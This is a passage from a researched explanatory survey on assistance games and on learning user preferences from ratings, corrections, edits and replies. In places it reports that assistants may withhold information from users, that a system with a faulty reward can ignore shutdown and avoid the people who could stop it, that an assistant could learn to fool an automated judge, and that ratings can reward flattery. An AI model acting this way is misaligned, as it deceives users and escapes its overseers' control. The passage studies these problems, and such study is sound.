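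If Kate already knows her taste and only slips occasionally, the assistant can order whatever she has asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its expected total loss then stays finite however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail when she is still learning. Suppose the new café is better on average but her first cup there is bad. She goes back to the usual place, the assistant takes her repeated requests as a settled preference, and she never gets the evidence that would change her mind. She might make the same mistake on her own, and this assistant only confirms it. A human model in which errors are random slips can't represent this mistake, because one unlucky cup affects every later request.

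A better assistant keeps ordering from the new café, at ever longer intervals, and otherwise follows Kate's most frequent request. As long as she most often asks for the option with the best average so far, the average loss per round shrinks to zero. Chan and colleagues trained assistants with a simulated person who was still learning her preferences, and these assistants behaved similarly. They first tried options on her behalf, then watched what she chose, then stuck with their best estimate. Assistants trained with someone who already knew her preferences did not explore.

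A person who learns well isn't necessarily easier to help. Suppose each drink is either good or bad, and Kate repeats her order after a good one and switches after a bad one. On her own, she never settles on the best café. But an assistant that knows her habit can infer from each request whether the last drink was good, so it can do as well as the best possible learner with direct access to her enjoyment. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model to people who avoid risk, and lets the assistant observe how much each option's results vary.

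All of this assumes that Kate's true taste exists before she discovers it. If drinking strong coffee for a month makes her like it, the assistant's experiments have changed the preference it was trying to measure.

### Does a shared goal remove the reason to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive. RLHF rewards a model when raters approve of its answers, so fooling the raters can raise its reward. In an assistance game, the score depends on the person's actual goal, θ. If the assistant books a noisy hotel and convinces Maya that it is quiet, she may thank it, but the booking still scores −1. This argument is sound within the game, but it assumes that the model of the human is correct and that the goal is fixed and really shared. Even then, the assistant may have reason to withhold information.

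Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied games in which each side sees only part of the world. They define interference as giving the human less information than an otherwise identical action would have given. Sometimes an assistant interferes to send a signal, because an omission can be a code for a fact that only the assistant knows. It may also interfere to learn what the human wants. If Maya always takes whatever looks best at that moment, the assistant might hide a large price difference to see whether she chooses quiet when price doesn't decide her choice. The assistant no longer has this second reason to interfere if Maya can tell it what she wants, or if she plays the game optimally.

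An assistant may also hide information because it expects the person to make mistakes. Suppose it models Maya with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which people err more often when options are close in value. Hotel A is better than hotel B by 1 on ordinary days and by 9 when there are roadworks outside B, and each kind of day is equally common. The assistant can show her a report on whether there are roadworks today. If she knows only the average gap of 5, the formula predicts that she will choose A 99.3% of the time. If she learns that today is an ordinary day, it predicts 73%. Her expected loss is 0.03 without the report and 0.14 with it, so the assistant hides the report for her benefit. That benefit depends on the formula, and if Maya actually compares hotels carefully, hiding the report doesn't help her.

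Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can allow for the missing information and still form well-calibrated beliefs. Users of real assistants rarely know the policy, so interference can still leave them with miscalibrated beliefs. Emmons and colleagues also prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference at the level of the whole policy, although it may require conventions that no ordinary person would follow.

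A wrong model of the human can also mislead the assistant. Say it is 60% confident that Maya wants the quiet hotel, books it, and hears nothing back. If it assumes she reports every mistake, it becomes certain after her silence. If it assumes she reports half of them, its confidence rises to 75%. If in fact she never complains, its confidence should have stayed at 60%.

An error in the reward function does more harm, because further evidence may not correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines systems that may have a programming mistake, such as a reversed sign, in the formula that turns θ into rewards. A system with such a mistake can learn θ perfectly and still ignore an instruction to shut down, because it calculates that continuing is better whatever θ is. Carey points out that the earlier theorems about deferring to people assume a correct belief about the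 reward. He argues that making the system uncertain about the formula too is not enough, because reasoning over every possible value function is intractable and any error left outside the uncertainty causes the same problem. He would rather have shutdown depend on one small, verified component than on the whole model, although he also shows that a faulty system may avoid situations in which people could use that component.

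The 2016 definition also assumes that θ doesn't change. A context-dependent taste such as "tea when sleepy" still fits, because one fixed reward function can include the condition. But if the assistant's actions can change θ, it can raise its score by making Maya easier to please. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to a more basic assumption, that a person has a utility function and the assistant is only unsure which one. If some of her values can't be measured against each other, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, there is no θ to find. This is less of a problem for a travel assistant, which needs only a good enough ranking of hotels, and people do manage to book them. That defence is weaker for choices between career and family.

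The theory is also hard to apply to a deployed product. In Minecraft, the researchers could compute the true score because they had supplied the blueprint, but no one knows Maya's θ. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing descriptions of tasks, having one language model play a user with a given task, and having another judge whether the assistant accomplished it. An assistant that fooled only the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge, so they expect "less incentive for deception". Some incentive would remain, because the assistant could still learn to fool the judge.

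### Assistance games with language models

A conversational assistant can't list every possible goal in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the single fixed θ with a changing set of goals in plain language. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to "vanilla cake for 12" and later add "no dairy". After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals, drops unlikely ones and compares the rest in pairs, and the assistant acts on the sets that win often enough. The assistant's reward is the number of active goals it satisfies. This method addresses the objection to fixed goals but not Berlin's objection, because counting goals assumes that satisfying one can make up for failing another.

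In shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of the method matched or beat an assistant that simply reread the whole conversation, at a somewhat higher cost. Language models played the users and gave most of the scores. A separate test on 30 multiple-choice questions shows that the difficulty lies in generating the candidate answers. When the right answer was among the candidates, pairwise comparison found it every time, while direct prompting found it 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison fell to 33%, about the same as the other methods.

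*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to make suggestions that increase the effect of the programmer's own actions, rather than trying to infer the programmer's goal. Training it this way requires predicting what the programmer will do. All the experiments used competitive programming problems, so it is not yet known whether the method works for everyday software.

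The closest counterpart to Maya's calculation is REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Like Choudhury and colleagues' method, it uses a language model to list what the user might mean and to simulate answers to possible questions. But it then estimates how good the best action would be after each answer, rather than counting bits, and subtracts a penalty for asking. The assistant asks only if the result exceeds the value of acting now.

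On cooking tasks with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain instead was nearly as accurate but asked more questions. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason didn't replace the calculation. Its accuracy improved little and unevenly, and it asked for very few clarifications at higher reasoning settings.

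REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can stop asking too soon. With the version of Maya whose answers are right 90% of the time, an assistant that is 86% confident books immediately, because booking now is worth 0.72 and asking once is worth 0.70. But if it could ask a second question whenever the first answer contradicted its best guess, and the errors were independent, asking would be worth about 0.81.

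These results also depend on simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies how the choice of simulator affects how well a trained assistant works with people, the problem Laidlaw and colleagues met with their eight models. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants on complete requests with parts withheld, and varies how much they may ask. It then tests them with real users and measures both the quality of the work and the burden on the users.

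Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared a version in which the assistant's answer ended the conversation with one in which the user could accept or correct it. Of the methods they tested on the small Llama-3.1-8B model, only REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when the user could correct it. It had calculated that answering first and accepting a correction was often as good as asking. Their standard simulated user corrects every answer that misses the point. They report that the method also worked with an inattentive simulated user, but they haven't yet tried it with real people, who may give up, rephrase the request, or fix the answer themselves without telling the assistant.

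## Learning from corrections, edits and replies during use

People react to an assistant's work even when it asks them nothing. Suppose Maya's assistant drafts an email to a hotel. She might rate the draft, tell the assistant to make it shorter, cut a paragraph herself, ask for something different, say nothing, or close the window. Each reaction is evidence about what she wanted, but each also leaves something open:

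| Reaction | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Whether the draft pleased her | Which part pleased her, and what she was comparing it with |
| Correction ("shorter") | Which way the draft should change | How far, and whether the same goes for other emails |
| Edit | A version she was willing to send | Why she changed it, and whether she would have liked another version more |
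| Follow-up message | What was missing, in her own words | Which parts comment on the draft and which are new requests |
| Silence | Very little | Whether she was satisfied, distracted or resigned |
| Leaving | That she had finished | Whether she got what she came for |

Users rarely say clearly that an assistant has done well. In the WildChat logs, Jin and colleagues found that only 1.25% of user messages expressed satisfaction, while 40% moved on to a new request. Developers therefore often have to infer success from silence or a change of subject.

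### Live feedback to robots and game agents

Early research in this area had people watch a robot or game character and give it positive or negative feedback as it acted. In TAMER (training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, the learner fits a model that predicts the trainer's feedback on each possible action, then picks the action with the highest prediction. According to the 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, TAMER assumes that the trainer has an ideal policy in mind, and that feedback on an action estimates how well things would go if the learner took that action and then followed the ideal policy. The feedback would therefore not depend on how well the learner currently performs.

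In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each trained an agent to play the video game Bowling. After 15 minutes of live feedback, every agent scored at least as well as its trainer had, though each trainer's score came from only two games. People can apparently teach a skill they lack if they can recognise a good result.

However, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) showed that TAMER's assumption about feedback was wrong, because the feedback people give depends on the learner's current policy. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), people in the 2017 experiment watched policies designed to be good, average or bad while the researchers tracked their feedback. People praise a mediocre action when it is an improvement and criticise it once the learner can do better.

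Suppose a trainer is teaching a robot to follow her. She privately scores each attempt out of 10, and her feedback is that score minus the robot's typical score. An attempt worth 5 gets +2 when the robot typically scores 3, but −2 once it typically scores 7. A method that treats feedback as a fixed property of the action would average the two to zero and rate the attempt as neutral.

The 2017 paper introduced an algorithm called COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans), which treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

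A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected total if the learner acts as it usually does. COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the size of the feedback. In the example, +2 makes the robot more likely to repeat the 5-point attempt while that is progress, and −2 makes it less likely to do so later. With feedback of this kind, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The researchers used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended it to agents that learn from raw images in Minecraft.

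If chatbot users judge in the same way, they may give a thumbs-down only because they have got used to better answers, even though their preferences have stayed the same. Ratings can also reward flattery and manipulation. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after it began to flatter its users.

Corrections are more specific than ratings because they indicate how the learner should change its behavior. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) describes Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, a 2015 algorithm that shares the acronym COACH with a different algorithm. The person signals only +1 or −1, for example to tell a robot that it should have moved faster or slower, so the robot still has to work out how much to change its speed. The learner also predicts what advice the person will give in each situation. It takes large steps where the advice has been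 consistent and small ones where it has conflicted.

### Learning from edits

An edit shows the finished result as well as the direction of the change. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the edits of developers at Tencent Cloud. Over 10,000 of them used the tool daily, triggering an average of 273 suggestion requests each.

Dong and colleagues train a code completion model on the code developers end up with, whether they accepted a suggestion, altered it or typed something else. When the editor requests a suggestion, the system records the blocks of code before and after the cursor. It tracks the code between them until the developer moves to another file or changes one of the blocks, then treats whatever is there as what the developer wanted. This can run to many lines, so a language model trims it to the piece the developer needed at the moment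 of the request. Another check removes faulty or unclear examples. The completion model then learns to produce the trimmed code from the surrounding blocks.

Sometimes the gap stays empty because the developer was deleting code or moving around the file. These cases teach the model when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 training examples, one empty case for every ten others worked best. With too many empty cases, the model failed to make suggestions that developers could have used.

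Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among external users, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. These are live users doing real work, but the five-month result comes from monthly measurements taken while the researchers kept improving their pipeline, not from a randomised comparison. Acceptance can also rise because a model makes only safe suggestions. The share of all code that the model wrote, which would not increase for that reason, rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%.

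An edit also shows only what someone settled for. Dong and colleagues warn that the final code may be a "compromise", such as a quick workaround. If a developer accepts a suggestion but would have written something better alone, the suggestion still becomes a training target. The pipeline also gives less weight to edits to which the model assigns very low probability, in order to remove "idiosyncratic user noise". That makes sense for a tool shared by thousands of people, but it may also reduce the weight of edits that reflect a developer's unusual habits.

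Code can be tested by running it, but Maya's email has no such test. Dong and colleagues leave tasks without a single correct answer to future work.

### Turning complaints into training pairs

Jin and colleagues train models using what users write after a disappointing answer. Their approach, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, has two versions.

In user-guided rewrites, the model revises its own answer in response to the user's complaint. Suppose someone asks how to make drawing a habit and then asks for some statistics. The model rewrites its advice to include statistics. A reward model scores both answers using a "persona", a written summary of what this user has liked in past conversations. The researchers discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower, and apply a second filter for general quality. They then use DPO to make the rewrite more probable than the original, given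 the persona and the conversation before the original answer. Because this prompt leaves out the complaint, the model learns to give the better answer the first time.

Persona-based rewards make it possible to train on requests that drew no complaint. The model writes 64 answers to a request, the reward model scores them based on the user's persona, and the best and worst become a training pair. The user's past messages affect this training only through the persona. Without a persona, the model would have to follow the majority preference, which is often not held by a large majority. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers for beginners.

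Jin and colleagues tested both versions on held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model predicted whether each user would prefer the new answer to the one ChatGPT had originally given:

| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the complaint | 46.3% |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% |
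| Persona-based rewards | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting alone, which added 13.8 points. Including the user's complaint added another 5.7. The persona made a bigger difference when o3 judged only how well an answer suited the individual user, raising the score from 52.7% to 61.0%.

Ten people also compared answers, preferring the two trained models' answers to the original model's 73% and 74% of the time. They judged other people's conversations, so they couldn't know what the original users would have thought. In a separate test on mathematics, simulated users only pointed out where a solution went wrong, and training on rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

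User-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the user evaluation with the filters, but only 2.5 without them. Jin and colleagues found four kinds of noise: low-quality prompts, harmful feedback, feedback that contradicts earlier requests, and "signals misaligned with common expectations". The last kind could easily include genuine but unusual tastes. The persona should protect some of these tastes, because the reward model uses it to score the rewrites. But if a user wants something unusual for the first time, the persona won't include it.

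### Scoring a reply with hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without both the rewrite and the reward model. Their method, self-distillation, relies on the fact that a language model can often tell what was wrong with its reply once it sees the user's response. The method leaves the reply as it is and computes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) twice. One calculation uses only the conversation up to the reply. The other adds the user's next message to the prompt, with an instruction to use it as a guide. The learning signal for each token is

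log (probability with the next message / probability without it)

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely.

In the researchers' example, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 60%, and gives it 70% when the complaint is included in the context. The signal for "YES" is log(0.7/0.6) = 0.15, which mildly encourages it. The probability of the comma after "YES" drops from 80% to 5%, because the model is more likely to stop there once the context includes the complaint. The comma's signal is therefore log(0.05/0.8) = −2.8. After training, the model is more likely to stop after one word when someone asks for a yes or no, even without a complaint. A thumbs-down would have counted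 against the whole reply, including the correct "YES".

The signal also stays small when the next message is unrelated to the reply. After a draft email, the question "What is 27*4?" produced signals close to zero throughout the email, while a request for a more formal version produced strongly negative signals on "Quick", "Hey" and "Just".

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 logged conversations, which gave them about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of a conversation so far, a reply and the user's next message. The conversations came from WildFeedback, the roughly 3% of WildChat that contains signs of feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies, so the models in training were learning from another system's mistakes. The table shows scores before and after training on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests general instructions, and on the "hard prompts" of ArenaHard,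 mostly mathematics and coding:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on random WildChat conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 14.0 → 13.4 |

The smaller model gained the most on general instructions but got worse at the hard prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the logged replies cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement didn't come from copying those replies. Language models judged the responses on both benchmarks, and the users whose messages guided the training never saw the results.

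The researchers also relate the signal to a hidden reward r(x, y), which stands for how much the user values reply y in conversation x. They make two assumptions that they call idealised. One is that the user chooses the next message much as in the Bradley–Terry model, so that a message's probability rises exponentially with the reward it brings. The other is that the language model takes in this message exactly as Bayes' rule would. The average signal for a whole reply is then

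r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where Z is a normalising term. On this basis, they interpret the method as implicitly maximising the user's hidden reward.

Even with both assumptions, the method can learn that a reply was good only if the reply changed what the user went on to say. Unlike the leftover term in DPO, Z depends on the reply, so it doesn't cancel when two replies are compared. If one reply is better than another by 5 whatever the user writes next, r and log Z are both 5 higher for the better reply, and the signal is the same for both replies.

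The tests of personalisation used simulated users, one of whom liked concise, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 interactions, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 in over 95%. When the user's taste was reversed after 250 interactions, the model quickly adapted. Unlike the assistant that used Bayes' rule, it doesn't keep a count of old answers that new ones must outweigh. But Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the summaries, working from the same description of the user's taste, so these results are weak evidence of how fast the method would adapt to a real person. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't tell a helpful correction from a user's attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

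### Choosing what a comment should change

Training on a request for a more formal email makes the model more formal in later work emails too. The user may have wanted that, or may simply have been writing to a difficult client. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate these cases. Their method, SLIFT, uses a language model to split each message into single comments and compare each one with the original request:

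- a "Fix" is something every fully valid answer needs, such as a correct fact or a length limit that the answer ignored
- a "Spec" is an optional refinement that suits some valid answers, such as explaining an idea with a kitchen analogy
- a "Null" gives no reliable guidance on the original request, such as a sudden request for a poem

SLIFT trains the model on the Fixes by self-distillation, so they become part of its normal behaviour. For the Specs, it trains a separate add-on that takes the request and the model's draft as input and either leaves the draft alone or suggests a refinement. It ignores the Nulls. When Qwen3-8B sorted comments from real conversations, it labelled 19% as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls, so self-distillation on whole messages would include a lot of material that shouldn't change the model's normal behaviour.

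On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole messages reached 49.6. The gains were smaller with logs from real users. Ministral3-14B improved by 3.8 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and by 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, but by only about 1 point on new requests from the same collection of real conversations. Learning when to leave a draft alone was important. When the researchers trained the add-on only on cases that needed a change, Ministral's IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6.

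Real feedback was also much less usable than simulated feedback. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether each piece of feedback was relevant to the answer, supported by it, specific, and possible to act on. Feedback met all four conditions for 97.0% of tasks in the simulated data, compared with 50.4% in the real data. The gap was almost as large (96.7% against 54.0%) after they matched the two sets for type of task, so task type explains little of it. Testing a method with simulated users is therefore probably easier than testing it with real ones.

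SLIFT's add-on also takes the request and the draft as input, but not the user's identity. So it could learn that explanations for children benefit from analogies, but not that Maya likes them.

### Thanks for a failure

A message can be clear, relevant and sincere and still be wrong about how well the assistant did. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, a single-author preprint, studied this problem in 127 simulated runs lasting up to a year. In each run, a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A "judge" then picked the attempts that looked successful, and the model trained on them overnight. Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. The first experiment compared five arrangements, with four or five runs of each:

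| Who decided what to learn from | Average score out of 100 after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

Models that evaluated their own work improved for several days and then declined. Kongsilp continued for a year with the version that also received user feedback. Its average peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while a single run that used the true outcome ended at 61.

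Kongsilp then built a separate model to score users' reactions, and kept it fixed so that the learner couldn't influence it. This worked badly with simulated users who were polite about failure. One shopper asked for loafers, got nothing and left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The scoring model gave this the top score. In three of the five runs, the learner trained on one to three such farewells on the first night, and its performance fell to almost zero and never recovered.

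A revised reader first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer genuine acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of five runs with this reader scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. By day 60, those four had dropped to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more for the runs with the true outcome. Kongsilp hasn't established whether this shortage caused the decline.

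Interpreting replies carefully can't help when the user doesn't know the result. In τ²-bench, a customer-service test, simulated customers see the conversation but not the database that holds their bookings. They often thanked the agent after it made a mistake. The revised reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it selected for training were failures. Over 30 days, training on customers' reactions lowered the larger model's success rate across all test tasks from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so misplaced thanks can't explain the whole fall. The difference was clearer on the airline tasks that both groups practised, where models trained on true outcomes finished at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions at 2%.

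Across 97 two-week runs on WebShop, models with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Without the runs that used the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61. The first night gives better evidence, because every model started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs where a separate model read the user's reactions, the model being trained learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven runs ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13 runs, only one ended below 28, and its model had never found anything to learn from.

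These models were tiny, and almost all they learned in WebShop was to complete a purchase instead of browsing until they ran out of steps. Kongsilp also designed the WebShop users, and the runs without the true outcome got extra retries, which may have affected the comparison. A few bad examples may not ruin a larger model, but it would still be learning from people who can't always check its work. Maya, for instance, will probably thank her assistant for a quiet hotel before she has slept there and can tell whether it is quiet.

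Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. If Maya asks to change rooms at midnight, her request is better evidence about the noise than her thanks were. To learn from that request, the assistant would have to wait for it and connect it to a booking made weeks earlier. Dong and colleagues describe the same difficulty with software projects that last for weeks, where it is hard to tell which suggestion led to the final code.

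## What feedback cannot reveal when preferences are fixed

Even if Maya's tastes never change and her assistant has unlimited evidence about them, several reward functions may still fit that evidence. Some of these ambiguities would lead the assistant to do the wrong thing, and some can be resolved only if its developers assume something about Maya that her behaviour can't confirm.

### The missing constant

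Under the Bradley–Terry formula, comparisons can't reveal a constant added to the rewards of both options, but that constant can matter when a system decides how long to carry on. Suppose a robot's task ends when it walks to a door, and people compare short clips of its movements, all of the same length. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the total of both clips equally, so these comparisons can't distinguish a penalty of 1 per step from a bonus of 1 per step. The penalty makes the robot hurry to the door, while the bonus makes it stay outside and keep walking.

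Comparing an option with nothing determines the constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people can compare clips of any length, including a single step against an empty clip worth zero, their answers determine the reward of every step that can happen. For Maya, the equivalent question is whether she would rather take a trip or stay at home.

The proof relies on people making mistakes, and on those mistakes following the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. We can then infer how close two hotels' rewards are from how often Maya picks the worse one. If she never made mistakes, her choices would reveal only how she ranks the hotels. Suppose she ranks hotel A above B and B above C. Their rewards could be 3, 2 and 0, or 3, 1 and 0. A waiting list that gives her A half the time and C half the time has an expected reward of 1.5 either way, so she should book B under the first set of rewards and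 join the waiting list under the second.

### Potential shaping

Watching what someone does leaves more open than asking for comparisons. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and define a new reward function

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows s, and γ is the discount factor. This change is called potential shaping. It adds a bonus for entering a state with a high Φ and an equal charge, after discounting, on the step that follows. Along any path these cancel out, except for −Φ at the starting state. Every path from that state therefore loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

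Suppose Kate works each morning either at home or in a café, and can stay where she is or move to the other place. The discount factor is 0.9. Setting Φ to 0 at home and 10 in the café turns r into r′:

| What Kate does | r | r′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walks from home to the café | −1 | 8 |
| Stays in the café | 1 | 0 |
| Goes home from the café | 0 | −10 |

Under r, Kate dislikes the walk and enjoys the café, while under r′ she loves the walk, gets nothing from the café and hates leaving it. Both reward functions predict that she will walk to the café and stay there. Under both, staying at home is 0.8 worse for her than walking, and leaving the café is 2.8 worse than staying. So if she makes more mistakes when options are close in value, both also predict the same mistakes.

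Now suppose roadworks block the route, so that whenever Kate sets out she ends up back at home. Under r, she gets −1 for setting out and no later reward to make up for it, so she stays in. Under r′, she still gets 8 for setting out, so she does it every morning. Watching her for a week would show which is right, as long as she knows about the roadworks.

This works only because the table assigns one number to each action. The 8 includes 9 points for reaching the café, which Kate no longer reaches. If the learner awards those 9 points only when she arrives, a walk that ends at home scores −1 under both reward functions, and they agree again. In that form, potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. The danger is a learned reward that has the old environment built into it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes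 a simulated four-legged ant that learned to walk from demonstrations. After the researchers disabled two of its legs, the ant failed completely with a method whose reward had the training conditions built into it, but learned a new way to crawl with a method that separated out the shaping term.

### Which gaps matter for which use

Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited data from each common source would leave open:

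| Unlimited evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Actions of someone who always chooses optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Actions of someone whose mistakes follow the assumed formula | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its chance outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping that gives every starting state the same Φ |
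| Error-free comparisons of whole episodes | The same shaping, the scale of the rewards, and possibly more |
| Error-free choices between gambles over whole episodes | The same shaping, and the scale of the rewards |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing about steps that can happen |

Most of these gaps are harmless if the system only needs the best policy for the environment where it learned. The exception is the gap left by error-free comparisons, because the waiting-list problem can arise wherever outcomes depend on chance.

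Using a learned reward in a new environment is much riskier. Suppose Maya takes a taxi that is early half the time and late half the time, and her choices show that the ride is worth 0 to her on average. The reward could be 1 for an early ride and −1 for a late one, or the reverse. Then a better route becomes available, and the taxi is early 90% of the time. The ride is now worth 0.8 under the first reward and −0.8 under the second, so an assistant that had learned the second would avoid the better route. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the dynamics change, the learned reward can imply almost any value for an action. The proof covers every source whose evidence depends only on the expected total reward of each action, which includes all observations of behaviour in the table. It also requires a reward that can depend on the outcome as well as the action.

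Combining two kinds of feedback helps when each reveals something about a person's preferences that the other doesn't. However, Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback have similar gaps in a fixed environment, so adding demonstrations to comparisons may reveal less than observing the same person in a new environment.

### When the person may be irrational

All of this assumes that the assistant knows how Maya turns her preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Suppose Maya always books the quiet hotel, and let R be a reward function that favours quiet. Her bookings fit all of these explanations:

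- she is rational, and her reward function is R
- she is anti-rational, meaning that she always picks what she wants least, and her reward function is −R
- she is indifferent to everything, and books quiet hotels out of a fixed habit

Suppose Maya always books quiet hotels. She could be rational and choose the best option under a reward function R, or anti-rational and choose the worst option under −R. These are always the same option, so both explanations predict the same bookings in any environment. She could also be indifferent and follow a habit that specifies the same booking in every situation. But to please Maya, an assistant should book a quiet hotel if she is rational and a noisy one if she is anti-rational, while either will do if she is indifferent.

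Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, doesn't single out the right one. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses an explanation. The habit explanation just describes what Maya does. The rational explanation needs only an R that gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and two minus signs turn it into the anti-rational one. For people who choose partly at random, Rawat and Rust similarly use the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward, which makes the model fit perfectly. The true explanation also has to reproduce Maya's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than these. It is probably longer, because it has to describe how she goes wrong when she is tired or in a hurry. If she once booked the wrong dates by accident, an R that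 rewards whatever she does counts those dates as what she wanted.

The extra information has to come from assumptions about people. Developers could assume that Maya usually chooses hotels well, that she complains about things she dislikes, or that "I shouldn't have booked that" means she made a mistake. Her words alone can't replace such assumptions, since an anti-rational Maya might complain about what she loves.

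Assumptions about how a person makes decisions also have to be specific. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that assuming someone's decisions are close to the best possible is not enough to identify their preferences, even with unlimited data. In the paper's setting, it can be enough to assume that the person ignores some of the information but makes the best use of the rest.

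People can rule out an anti-rational Maya and work out what their friends want because they share many assumptions about human beings. Developers can build these assumptions into their systems. The difficulty is more serious when reasonable assumptions disagree. For example, someone who checks her phone a hundred times a day may want to, or may have a habit she would gladly lose, and a count of how often she checks it is consistent with both explanations.

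### How the human model decides the answer

Even when researchers agree that people are roughly rational, their conclusions depend on what they think people are judging. The usual model assumes that people compare two clips by adding up the rewards in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the decisions instead, and measure this by regret:

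regret = sum over the clip of V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

V* is the expected total reward from state s under the best policy, and Q* is the expected total if the agent takes action a first and then follows that policy. A clip of only optimal actions has zero regret.

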